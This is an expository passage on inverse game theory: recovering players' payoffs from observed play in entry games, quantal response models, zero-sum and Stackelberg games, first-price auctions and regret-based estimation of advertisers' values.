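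In Ciliberto and Tamer's study, each market is a route between two airports, and the players are airlines such as American, Delta, United and Southwest. The effect of a competitor can differ from one airline to another. De Paula reports that longer distances greatly reduced Southwest's estimated payoff from serving a route and slightly increased that of the traditional carriers. This fits the industry's own impression that Southwest prefers shorter routes. (Airlines make such decisions repeatedly, and later work models them as a game that unfolds over time.)

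The bounds don't depend heavily on Nash equilibrium either. Suppose we assume only that firms avoid actions that can never be their best choice, and expect their rivals to do the same. According to Molinari, the predictions for these entry games are then similar to those of Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies allowed. In a contested market, for example, neither assumption rules out any of the four possible outcomes.

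### Variables that affect only one firm

Data from markets that one firm always enters can narrow the set to a point. Suppose that some markets are in firm 2's home region, where its costs are so low that it enters whatever firm 1 does, and that the region makes no other difference to firm 1. In these markets firm 1 always faces a rival, so it enters exactly when e_1 ≥ t_1. If it enters 60% of them, t_1 is 0.4. The curve then gives t_2 = 0.58, so the analyst now knows both firms' payoffs. The second equation gives s = 0.64, the share of contested markets that went to firm 1.

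This is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects one player's payoff but not the other's. Tamer (2003) proved that such a variable can identify the payoffs, without any assumption about equilibrium selection, if its range is wide enough to make one firm's decision practically certain. The other firm then faces an ordinary one-person choice. Distance comes close to doing this for airlines, since Southwest is very unlikely to enter very long routes. But the estimate depends on extreme cases, which may be rare, and De Paula notes that its accuracy improves more slowly than usual as the sample grows.

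### Estimating the selection rule

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, used exclusion restrictions to estimate a selection rule together with the payoffs. They assumed that the firms play equilibrium π with probability

exp(β·y(π)) / Σ exp(β·y(π′)),

where y(π) lists features of the equilibrium, β is the weight on each feature, and the sum runs over all equilibria of the game. One feature is whether the equilibrium is in pure strategies, and another is whether it gives the firms the highest total profit. The method requires computing every equilibrium, mixed ones included, which could take 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions each. Bajari and colleagues therefore arranged the calculation so that they didn't have to repeat this step for each new guess at the payoffs.

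They applied the method to 414 highway paving contracts that California awarded in 1999 and 2000. In all, 271 contractors submitted bids. Preparing a bid is costly, so deciding whether to bid is like deciding whether to enter a market. Bajari and colleagues modelled this decision for the four largest firms and took the others' decisions as given. The exclusion restriction came from each firm's distance to the site, which affects its own costs of hauling asphalt but not its rivals' costs. The estimated weights were as follows:

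| Feature of the equilibrium | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit | 6.4 | 5.6 to 7.5 |
| Another equilibrium is better for everyone | −5.4 | −6.7 to −4.1 |
| High Nash product | 4.4 | 3.0 to 6.5 |
| Pure strategies | −1.4 | −2.5 to 0.2 |

The Nash product is high when firms would lose a lot by departing from the equilibrium. A weight of 6.4 makes an equilibrium with the highest total profit about 600 times as likely as one without it, other things equal. Bajari and colleagues take this as a sign of tacit collusion, though a mild form, since no firm could gain by deviating alone. They also conclude that the contractors favoured mixed strategies, but the interval for the weight on mixed strategies includes zero.

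The other weights may be unreliable too. The estimated bidding cost for one firm, Kiewit Pacific, is about $160,000, or 5% of the average winning bid, whereas Bajari and colleagues cite an industry estimate of 1%. They also assume a form for the selection rule, and de Paula warns that the wrong form will probably distort the payoff estimates as well. Some such assumption is hard to avoid because larger games typically have more equilibria than the observed frequencies could distinguish, even if the payoffs were known.

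### Sharp identified sets

Another line of work makes no assumption about selection but tries to use all the information in the data. An identified set is sharp if every payoff in it fits the data under some selection rule. Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds are sharp with two firms that either enter or stay out, but they can be too wide with more firms or actions. Suppose a model predicts either outcome A or B in half of all markets, and either C or D in the other half. If A occurs in 40% of markets, B in 30%, and C and D in 15% each, no outcome exceeds its limit of 50%. But A and B together occur in 70% of markets, which no selection rule could produce.

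Two papers from 2011 solved this problem, one by Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari and the other by Galichon and Henry. For pure strategies, the solution is to check, for every group of outcomes, that an outcome in the group occurs no more often than the game has at least one equilibrium in the group. There may be a huge number of groups. If three burger chains can each open no outlets, one, or at least two in a town, there are 27 outcomes and more than 134 million groups.

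Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, returns to single outcomes to save computing time. If the firms' random payoff terms are independent, the probability that an outcome is an equilibrium is the product of one best-response probability per firm. With a standard choice of distribution, each of these probabilities has an exact formula and the resulting inequalities are convex, so a computer can find bounds on the payoffs without searching through every possible value. Including a random term common to all the firms in a market adds some computation but preserves most of this advantage.

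In a game of entry by Walmart and Kmart, Koh computed ranges for nine parameters in 112 seconds. A search for the sharp set took 3.9 hours of computing time, even after Koh had narrowed it with the quick method. The computation for the burger chains took 7.8 hours, spread over six processes. The quick method gives a larger set than the sharp one. In the two-firm example, Koh's inequalities would allow t_1 = 0.3 and t_2 = 0.55, although the two firms would then enter together in 31.5% of markets under any selection rule, instead of the observed 25%.

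These sets are also harder to estimate than single numbers when data are limited. Kaido, Molinari and Stoye (2021) show in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* that an analyst can estimate each inequality accurately and still get the set wrong, for example where two boundaries meet in a narrow tip.

### Predictions when the rules change

Bajari and colleagues argue that an analyst needs a selection rule to simulate what would happen under a new policy. But the policy may change that rule. The game theorist Roger Myerson observed that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it, and therefore play it. A new law, or just the debate about it, could do this.

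Suppose that a tax takes 0.1 from each of the two firms in every market they share, which raises both t_1 and t_2 by 0.1. Both firms would then enter between 15% and 16% of markets, whatever the selection rule. Firm 1 would be alone in between 50% and 60% of markets if it kept getting the same fraction of contested markets as before, but anywhere between 24% and 77% if the selection rule could change. So the same data can support a precise prediction about how often the firms would compete, but almost none about which firm would be alone in a market.

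Ciliberto and Tamer reported a range of this kind for how repealing a law would affect entry by airlines. Kline and Tamer (2024) provide a general method in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*. For each payoff in the identified set, they find all the equilibria of the new game and the outcomes those could produce, then average over the terms the analyst can't observe. The resulting set of predictions also accounts for the limited sample size. The new game can have different payoffs, different players or even a different solution concept. They allow mixed strategies because the new game may have no pure equilibrium. For example, if each of three firms in a ring wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out, no combination of pure choices satisfies all three. Their application, also to airlines, took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

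This seems a better default than applying an estimated selection rule to new circumstances, at least when the change is large. The estimated rule is still useful as a description of the past and as one scenario within the range.

### What the players know about each other

The models so far assume that firms know each other's payoffs. Molinari gives the usual justification, that firms in a settled industry know their rivals well. Alternatively, each firm may know its own u_i but only the probability distribution of its rival's. Both firms may then enter a market and regret it. An analyst who assumed complete information would conclude that both could profit there despite the competition, and would underestimate how much each firm's entry lowers the other's payoff.

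When players have private information, several equilibria can help us infer their payoffs. *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (2009), by Andrew Sweeting, studies when radio stations play their commercials. Suppose two stations in each town choose between two times, and each station's private reasons are independent of the other's. If the stations play the same equilibrium in every town, their choices are uncorrelated across towns, which doesn't show whether they want to play commercials at the same time. But suppose stations choose the first time with probability 0.8 in half of the towns and 0.2 in the rest. Overall, each station chooses it half the time, yet both choose it in 34% of towns instead of the 25% expected by chance. The excess shows both that there is more than one equilibrium and that the stations want to choose the same time. If they wanted to avoid each other, the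 correlation would be negative.

Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang proved a general version of this result in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information* (2012). Their result lets the analyst in the harbour example tell friends from enemies, but only if the private reasons are independent. If both stations respond to local traffic that the analyst doesn't observe, their choices will be correlated even with a single equilibrium.

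The analyst may not know which of these assumptions about information is right. Paul Grieco's 2012 study of local grocery markets allows for both private information and information that the firms share but the analyst lacks. In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2023), Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni make a weaker assumption, that players know at least their own payoffs and the distribution of everyone else's. To cover whatever else players might know, they use a version of correlated equilibrium in which the signals can carry information about payoffs. For supermarkets in Italy, this gave different payoff estimates and predictions from a model with complete information.

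## Recovering payoffs from players who make mistakes (from 1995)

Entry models attribute the variation they can't predict to payoffs that the analyst doesn't see. But people also make mistakes, and Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built these into the definition of equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best one. How good an action is depends on what the other players do, including their mistakes.

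In the most common version, the logit, a player chooses action j with probability

exp(λ·u_j) / Σ exp(λ·u_k),

where u_j is the expected payoff of action j and the sum runs over all of the player's actions. The number λ measures how closely the player's choices follow the payoffs. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer and closer to always choosing a best response.

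The formula holds if players misjudge each payoff by a random amount, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve), and then pick the option that looks best. The random amount could also reflect private reasons, like those of the radio stations, instead of errors, and the choices would look the same.

### What mistakes reveal

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does. Someone who always defects shows only that the gain isn't negative. A player with λ = 1 defects 73% of the time, which is more informative. With two actions, the logit formula becomes

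λ·(u_1 − u_2) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the frequency of the first action. If p is 73%, the right-hand side is about 1. It is 2.2 if p is 90%, and 4.6 if p is 99%. So an analyst who knows λ can infer how much better one action is, as well as which one is better.

An analyst who doesn't know λ learns only the product. A player with λ = 1 who gains 1 by defecting behaves exactly like a player with λ = 10 who gains 0.1. The difference matters if the rules change. Suppose a new fine takes 0.5 from anyone who defects. The first player still gains 0.5 by defecting, and does so 62% of the time. The second now loses 0.4, and defects only 2% of the time. An analyst who saw how the players responded to the fine could work out λ, but the original record can't supply it. (If a single agent's irrationality can take any form at all, the problem is worse still.)

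Mistakes don't reveal the nonstrategic component of payoffs either, because players would also defect 73% of the time in the strategically equivalent game where mutual defection is best for everyone.

They also don't settle the harbour example by themselves. Suppose that Column goes to the harbour 25% of the time, Row goes 73% of the time, and λ is 1. Row may be a friend who gains 7 from meeting Column at the harbour and 1 from meeting Column at the station, or a fugitive who loses 2 from meeting Column at either place. Both sets of payoffs fit these frequencies. If Column then takes a job at the harbour and starts going there half the time, the friend will go to the harbour 95% of the time and the fugitive 50%. The job serves as an exclusion restriction. It wouldn't have helped in this way at a mixed Nash equilibrium, where Column's frequencies would have stayed the same.

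### Fit to laboratory play

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so people's choices can test the model. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran such a test in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), with a game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. When a match paid Row 80 cents, 48% of Row players chose Top. Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff for a match on Top to 320 cents. Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's choices, because Column's payoffs stayed the same, but 96% of Row players chose Top. QRE correctly predicts an increase. But the logit version doesn't fit well with a single λ, because the Row players' choices imply a value about six times as high as the Column players' choices do.

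Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) that a good fit may mean little, because QRE can rationalise any behaviour in a single game without strong assumptions about the errors. For example, suppose Up is worth 1 more than Down, but a player chooses Down 90% of the time. QRE can explain this if the player overrates Down by about 2 nine times out of ten and underrates it by about 18 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, but they make Down look better 90% of the time.

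One reply is to compare several games and assume that the errors follow the same distribution in all of them. If Up were worth 3 more than Down in a second game, overrating Down by 2 would no longer be enough, and the player would have to choose Up. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a test that works for any shape of errors. For two games, it requires that

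Σ (u_j′ − u_j)·(p_j′ − p_j) ≥ 0,

where u_j and p_j are the expected payoff and frequency of action j in the first game, and u_j′ and p_j′ are those in the second. Roughly, actions that have become more attractive must also have become more common. With more games, a similar inequality must hold around every cycle of games, much as GARP restricts cycles of purchases.

Melo and colleagues ran the test on laboratory data from several matching games like Goeree and Holt's. They rejected QRE when they pooled all the subjects, but failed to reject it for more than half of the subjects when they tested each one separately. They conclude that people differ a lot. That seems plausible, though one person's choices also provide less evidence for rejecting QRE.

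Another reply is to restrict how choices respond to payoffs within a game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed such conditions in 2005 and called a QRE that satisfies them regular. Players must choose every action sometimes, choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often when its payoff rises, without sudden jumps. These conditions exclude the player who usually picks Down. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) cites extensive evidence that regular QRE fits behaviour in experiments, but *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports a game in which people mostly chose one action and no regular QRE can match what they did.

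Regularity alone lets us infer only the order of a player's expected payoffs from a single record. We infer the sizes of the differences by assuming a logit curve. Under the logit, a player who picks the better action 99.9% of the time has about seven times as much to gain from it as one who picks it 73% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the ratio is about five.

### Differentiating through the equilibrium

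Computer scientists like QRE for a more practical reason. A small change in payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium jump, but a QRE usually moves smoothly, so an algorithm can improve a guess at the payoffs little by little. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, developed such an algorithm for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It works as follows:

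1. Guess the payoffs, and compute the QRE.
2. Calculate how probable the observed actions are at that equilibrium.
3. Calculate how this probability would change if each payoff changed slightly. Differentiating the equations that define the equilibrium gives the answer without solving a new game for each payoff.
4. Adjust the payoffs to make the observed actions more probable, and repeat.

The first step is manageable because a zero-sum game has only one logit QRE. The zero-sum assumption also removes some of the usual ambiguities. Row and Column can't both be trying to meet, and a term in Row's payoff that depends only on Column's action no longer cancels, because it now affects Column's own incentives. But many different payoffs usually still fit the observed frequencies. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 payoffs to find but only 18 independent frequencies. Ling and colleagues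 therefore express the payoffs through a few unknown parameters. They also set λ to 1.

They tested the method on three simulated games:

- In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the stakes depended on two observed features of each round. The estimates generally improved with more data, but with 200 observations they could end up far from the truth.
- In a poker game with a stacked deck of four cards, the task was to infer the odds of each card from the players' bets. Counting cards would be simpler, but the bets reveal what players believe about the deck, which may be wrong.
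- In a security game, a defender divided five guards between two targets, and each guard had a 50% chance of stopping an attack. The method recovered the values of the targets from the defender's choices alone.

In the poker game, a full plan says what to do with every possible card, so with 13 cards each player would have 67 million plans. Ling and colleagues avoid listing them by working with the probability of each sequence of moves, since there would be only 52 sequences. The follow-up paper *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) sped up the computation by several orders of magnitude and allowed a more general model of mistakes.

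In rock-paper-scissors, increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made the predicted play more accurate but didn't improve the payoff estimates. Predicting play accurately is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has found the right payoffs.

Outside zero-sum games, there can be several QREs. In the battle of the sexes, if both players have λ = 2, they nearly always go to the opera in one QRE and to the football in another. The analyst then needs a selection rule again. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition that guarantees a single QRE for any number of players. The condition is that C plus its transpose has no negative eigenvalues, where C is the matrix of all the players' costs. This is quite restrictive, because in an ordinary two-player game it requires the costs that the players impose on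 each other to sum to zero. It is less restrictive when players' costs also rise with how often they use an action themselves.

Yu and colleagues also differentiate through the equilibrium, but to design costs that produce desirable behaviour. In one simulation, four rovers would collide if they all took the shortest path, and the algorithm finds tolls that make them all circle counterclockwise. That simulation doesn't test whether the method can recover costs from observed play.

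### Learning from a follower's mistakes

An analyst who is also a player can choose which data to collect. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. For example, a website might set prices and watch what customers buy. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the leader can learn the follower's payoffs more easily if the follower makes mistakes.

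In their example, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's number first:

| | Follower: action 1 | Follower: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: action 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader: action 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays action 2, so the leader should play action 2 too, and never learns how close the follower's payoffs are. A follower with λ = 8 plays action 1 about 31% of the time, which reveals that the gap between those payoffs is only 0.1. Against this follower, the leader should play action 1, which is worth about 32 on average, while action 2 is worth about −30.

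Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower has n. If the leader plays one action repeatedly, the frequencies of the follower's responses give the differences between the follower's n payoffs against that action. After doing this for all m actions, the leader knows everything about the follower's payoffs that can affect the follower's behaviour. So m leader strategies are enough, however many actions the follower has. Earlier algorithms for a perfectly rational follower could need exponentially many observations in the size of the game.

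In practice the leader sees individual actions and has to estimate the frequencies. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed is proportional to

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

for an average error of ε/λ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. The ρ is important because a leader can't measure how bad an action is without seeing it a few times. A highly rational follower makes some mistakes so rarely that the advantage disappears.

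Wu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games because they could not get real data from security applications. In games with ten actions each, using only the leader's ten pure actions worked much better than spreading the same number of observations over 100 or more mixed strategies. When the follower was more rational, replacing any leader strategy that nearly always drew the same response improved the estimates, but they still got worse as λ rose.

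All this assumes that the leader knows λ. Wu and colleagues point to earlier experiments on people, which found values of 7.6 in some cases and between 4 and 16 in others, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An analyst who knows only that λ is between 4 and 16 would know the payoff differences only up to a factor of four. (*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same model of mistakes for players whose actions vary continuously, as prices do.)

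### Zero-sum games as linear equations

Most analysts can't control either player. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out what they can learn by watching a zero-sum game, in research that first appeared at a conference in 2025. Let r_a be the frequency of Row's action a, and c_b the frequency of Column's action b. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives

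Σ_b c_b·(Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)) = (1/λ)·ln(r_a / r_1)

for each of Row's actions other than the first, where Q(a, b) is Row's payoff. Column's actions give similar equations with the opposite sign on the right. If Row has m actions and Column has n, there are m + n − 2 equations. They are linear in the payoffs, so there is no need to compute an equilibrium for each guess.

To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions. The data then identify the weights if and only if the matrix multiplying them has rank d, which means that d of the equations are independent. Having at least d equations isn't enough. Suppose the only unknown in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is the size of the stakes. There are four equations, but both players choose each action a third of the time whatever the stakes, so every equation reduces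 to 0 = 0. If rock beating scissors counted double, the frequencies would depend on the stakes, going from about a third each for tiny stakes to about a quarter rock, a half paper and a quarter scissors for huge ones.

To estimate the weights, the analyst replaces the true frequencies with the observed ones and finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all the equations. With N observations, the squared error in the payoffs, summed over the whole matrix, is with probability 1 − δ at most proportional to

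(m² + n² + (m + n)·log(1/δ)) / N.

So halving the error takes about four times as much data. If the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues instead report all weights that nearly satisfy the equations and aren't too large. This set approaches the identified set at the same rate.

They simulated both cases, 100 times for each sample size from 1,000 to a million. With two features and an identified game, the errors shrank about as the theory predicts. With six features and a game that was only partly identified, the estimated payoffs didn't converge to the true payoffs, but the play predicted from them did converge to the true play.

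Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games. At each step, the players act as if Q were the immediate reward plus the value of what they expect to happen afterwards, called the continuation value. The analyst works backwards from the last step. At each one, they recover Q from the same kind of equations and subtract the continuation value to get the reward. This also requires an estimate of how actions change the state. The reward at a given step is identified only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one.

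They simulated a game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, again 100 times for each sample size:

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

In theory, ten times as much data should cut the errors to about a third. The error in predicted play fell by that much, but the error in rewards fell by only about 40%.

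### Estimating payoffs and rationality together

Liao and colleagues also assume that λ is known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to drop this assumption. The equations contain only the product of λ and the payoffs, so doubling all the payoffs and halving λ changes nothing. They therefore require the squares of the feature weights to sum to 1. Solving the equations gives λ times each weight, so the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers is λ, and dividing by it gives the weights. This works if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player doesn't choose every action equally often.

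They compared this with the standard method on simulated games with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 observations and a true λ of 0.5. The average errors in the weights over 50 trials were as follows:

| Method | Value of λ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Estimated | 0.12 |
| Standard | 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.04 |

This comparison supports the blind method less strongly than Virk and colleagues conclude. Assuming a λ twice the true value halves all the weights, and since the true weights have length 1, that alone causes an error of 0.5. Assuming half the true value doubles the weights and causes an error of 1. The blind method avoids these errors because it starts with the correct length, which is as informative about the scale as the correct λ.

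In another simulation, Virk and colleagues gave the method lengths ranging from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The method still recovered the relative sizes of the weights accurately, but its estimate of λ was wrong by the same factor as the length. They also applied it to simulated Markov games with eight states, where the estimated rewards were only slightly less accurate when the method also had to estimate how the state changes.

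So the method can find which features matter most to the players without knowing λ, but it can't tell whether they are careful people with little at stake or careless people with a lot at stake. It also assumes, as Liao and colleagues do, that both players have the same λ. Goeree and Holt's experiment makes that doubtful for people. To find the scale of the payoffs, an analyst needs to know the size of at least one, such as a fee or a fine, and see how the players respond to it.

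## Inferring bidders' values in auctions (from 2000)

The winner of an auction pays in money, which gives the analyst a payoff of known size that the quantal response methods lacked. A bidder who values an item at v and buys it for p gains v − p, and a bidder who loses gains nothing. The analyst usually knows the rules and sees the bids, so only v is left to find. All-zero payoffs are ruled out too, because they would give no one a reason to pay. Few other games have these advantages, and economists have probably solved the inverse problem better for auctions than for any other game.

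Setting the loser's payoff to zero is still an assumption. Suppose a firm values a contract at 5 but would lose 2 if its only rival got it. Winning instead of losing is worth 7 to this firm, so it bids exactly like a firm that values the contract at 7 and doesn't care about its rival.

### Inverting a first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone bids in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who bid their full value would gain nothing by winning, so bidders "shade" their bids below their values. How much they shade depends on the competition, which the analyst can measure from the bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, used this to infer values from bids.

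Suppose there are n bidders whose values follow the same distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids below b, and g(b) the density of rival bids at b, which is how fast G rises there. Someone who bids b beats all the rivals with probability G(b)^(n−1), so their expected gain is

(v − b)·G(b)^(n−1).

Bidding slightly more makes winning more likely, but it also costs more whenever the bidder would have won anyway. At the best bid these effects balance:

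(v − b)·(n − 1)·G(b)^(n−2)·g(b) = G(b)^(n−1).

Dividing both sides by everything that multiplies v − b gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)·g(b)).

The analyst can estimate every term on the right-hand side of the equation from the bids. The textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* points out that the amount added to the bid is large where few rivals bid close to b and shrinks as the number of bidders grows.

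For example, suppose there are two bidders, and bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5. Then G(b) is 2b and g(b) is 2, so v = b + b = 2b, and values are uniform between 0 and 1. If three bidders had produced the same distribution of bids, each value would be only 1.5 times the bid.

In practice the analyst estimates G and g, calculates a value for every observed bid, and then estimates the distribution of those values. There is no need to guess the shape of the distribution or to solve for an equilibrium. Guerre and colleagues proved that bids and the number of bidders identify the distribution, and they found the fastest rate at which any method can approach it as data accumulate. (*Estimation of Standard Auction Models* (2022) applies the same best-response reasoning to bidders whose values follow different distributions.)

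The seller can use the result to choose better rules. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, a minimum price of 0.5 would raise average revenue from 0.33 to 0.42, even though the item would go unsold a quarter of the time.

### What the assumptions contribute

An analyst can't tell from the bids alone that doubling them is right. If the winner actually paid the second-highest bid, bidders would do best to bid their true values, and an analyst who assumed a first-price auction would infer values twice as high as the real ones.

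The formula also assumes values are independent and private, so that other people's values tell a bidder nothing about their own. Suppose half the auctions are for ordinary items, with values uniform between 0 and 1, and half are for fine items, with values uniform between 0 and 2. The two bidders know which kind of item is for sale, but the analyst doesn't. A bid of 0.8 must be for a fine item and come from a value of 1.6. An analyst who pools all the auctions finds that G(0.8) is 0.9 and g(0.8) is 0.5, and infers a value of 2.6. Values aren't private when companies bid for an oil field, because it is worth much the same to all of them. A company that wins learns that its rivals were less optimistic, so it has to allow for this when it bids.

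The assumption that bidders play the equilibrium matters just as much. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and both bidders use a rule of thumb of bidding 80% of their values, the formula again doubles every bid, so the analyst overestimates every value by 60%.

Finally, the derivation assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Risk-averse bidders shade their bids less, because they would rather accept a smaller profit than risk losing. If bidders care about the square root of their profit, the amount to add to each bid is half as large, and values in the two-bidder example are 1.5 times the bids. The same bids therefore fit both risk-neutral bidders with values up to 1 and risk-averse bidders with values up to 0.75. A minimum price of 0.5 would raise revenue to 0.42 in the first case but lower it to 0.29 in the second.

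Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong showed in 2009 that an exclusion restriction can separate these cases. If the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to their values, the analyst can compare auctions of different sizes. With a third bidder, the highest bids would reach 0.67 if bidders are risk-neutral and 0.60 if they are risk-averse.

The data can sometimes reveal a mistake. Equilibrium bids rise with value, so if the formula assigns a lower value to a higher bid, the model must be wrong. But this test would not detect any of the mistakes in these examples.

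### Low regret instead of equilibrium

Economists had already tried to infer values without assuming equilibrium. In 2003, Philip Haile and Elie Tamer assumed only that bidders in ascending auctions don't bid above their values or let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. These assumptions give bounds on values, but Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, note that the bounds are often very wide and don't carry over directly to repeated auctions.

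Each time someone uses a search engine, it auctions the ad positions on the results page. In the common generalized second-price (GSP) auction, it multiplies each advertiser's bid by a score and ranks advertisers by the result. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Competitors come and go, and many advertisers use software that keeps adjusting their bids. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that there is a lot of evidence that regular bidders in such auctions aren't at an equilibrium, since their bids move in cycles.

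Nekipelov and colleagues assume instead that advertisers learn well enough to have low regret relative to the best single bid in hindsight. This is weaker than assuming equilibrium, because players at a Nash or correlated equilibrium have no regret on average. It also lets the analyst study one bidder at a time, without working out which equilibrium the others are playing.

The analyst doesn't know how low a bidder's regret is, so the method looks for pairs of a value v and a regret ε that fit the record together. For each alternative bid, let ΔP be the number of extra clicks it would have brought on average, and ΔC the extra cost. A pair fits if, for every alternative bid,

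v·ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

Suppose an advertiser keeps changing its bid and averages 10 clicks an hour at a cost of 10. Holding a higher bid throughout would have brought 14 clicks for 14, and holding a lower one would have brought 6 clicks for 4. If the advertiser values a click at v and its regret is at most ε, the higher bid gives 4v ≤ 4 + ε, so v is at most 1 + ε/4. The lower bid gives −4v ≤ −6 + ε, so v is at least 1.5 − ε/4. No value is consistent with an ε below 1. If ε is 1, v must be 1.25, and if ε is 3, v can be anything from 0.75 to 1.75.

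Each alternative bid gives a straight line on a graph of regret against value, and the pairs that fit the record lie on or above all the lines. The set of these pairs is therefore convex, and its lowest point gives the least regret that could explain the record. If the search engine can replay every auction with any other bid, it can compute the set exactly. If it has to rely on a sample of N auctions, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N / N)^(1/3) under mild conditions, almost as fast as for a method that assumes equilibrium.

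### Search advertising on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and analysed every ad listing in their accounts. To get a single estimate for each listing, they took the value with the lowest regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

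Advertisers' average bids were typically about 60% of these estimated values. In each account, around 30% of the listings fit with almost no regret or with negative regret, which is possible because a bidder who changes bids at the right moments can beat every fixed bid. The lowest regrets for the other listings were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that those advertisers were still learning. Advertisers also tended to bid further below their estimated values on listings with more regret, but the correlation was small.

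The 60% figure depends on choosing the lowest point of each set, and a bidder who makes mistakes may not be there. Microsoft's data also didn't include the true values, so nobody could check the estimates. (*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) computes similar sets for nine bidders in each of six markets, and suggests that their shape could help to identify the learning algorithm as well as the value.)

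### A check against known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, checked the method against values they had set themselves in an experiment. They divided 120 people into groups of five. Each group competed for five ad positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and participants could change their bids at any time. Within each group, Nisan and Noti randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half of the participants knew their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

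Half of the groups used GSP. The rest used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), under which advertisers pay for the loss they cause others and can never do better than bidding their true value. Even so, people under both rules kept changing their bids, increasingly often. Only 13.3% of the GSP auctions were consistent with the equilibrium that one of the standard methods assumes.

Nisan and Noti estimated the values from the second half of each session. Under VCG, the lowest-regret method had an error of 23.4% of the true value, the same as simply averaging each person's bids. Under GSP, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for a method that assumes each bidder best responds to the distribution of rival bids and 30.6% for one that assumes a particular equilibrium in every auction. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. The lowest-regret method's weaker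 assumption therefore didn't reduce accuracy or improve it much.

The estimates were least accurate for people with low values, who gained least from the auction. Those with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, compared with less than 6% for those with the highest. The lowest-value bidders bid too much, perhaps because losing is frustrating, and under GSP the lowest-regret method estimated their value at 137% of the true figure on average. Values were assigned at random, so differences in ability or education can't explain this.

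Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, improved on picking the value with the lowest regret by taking a weighted average of all possible values. Each value v gets the weight exp(−λ·R(v)), where R(v) is the regret the bidder would have had with that value. As in quantal response, they assume that people are more likely to behave in ways that cause less regret. Averaging helps when regret rises steeply on one side of its lowest point and slowly on the other. In one laboratory game with two actions per player, the true payoff was 10. Assuming equilibrium gave an estimate of 13.7, picking the lowest regret gave 13, and the weighted average gave 10.2.

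For the advertising experiment, the errors in coins (root mean square) and the share of estimates within 6 coins of the true value were as follows:

| Method | VCG error | VCG within 6 | GSP error | GSP within 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.5 | 62% | 9.7 to 9.9 | 42% to 48% |
| Lowest regret | 6.3 | 63% | 8.0 | 57% |
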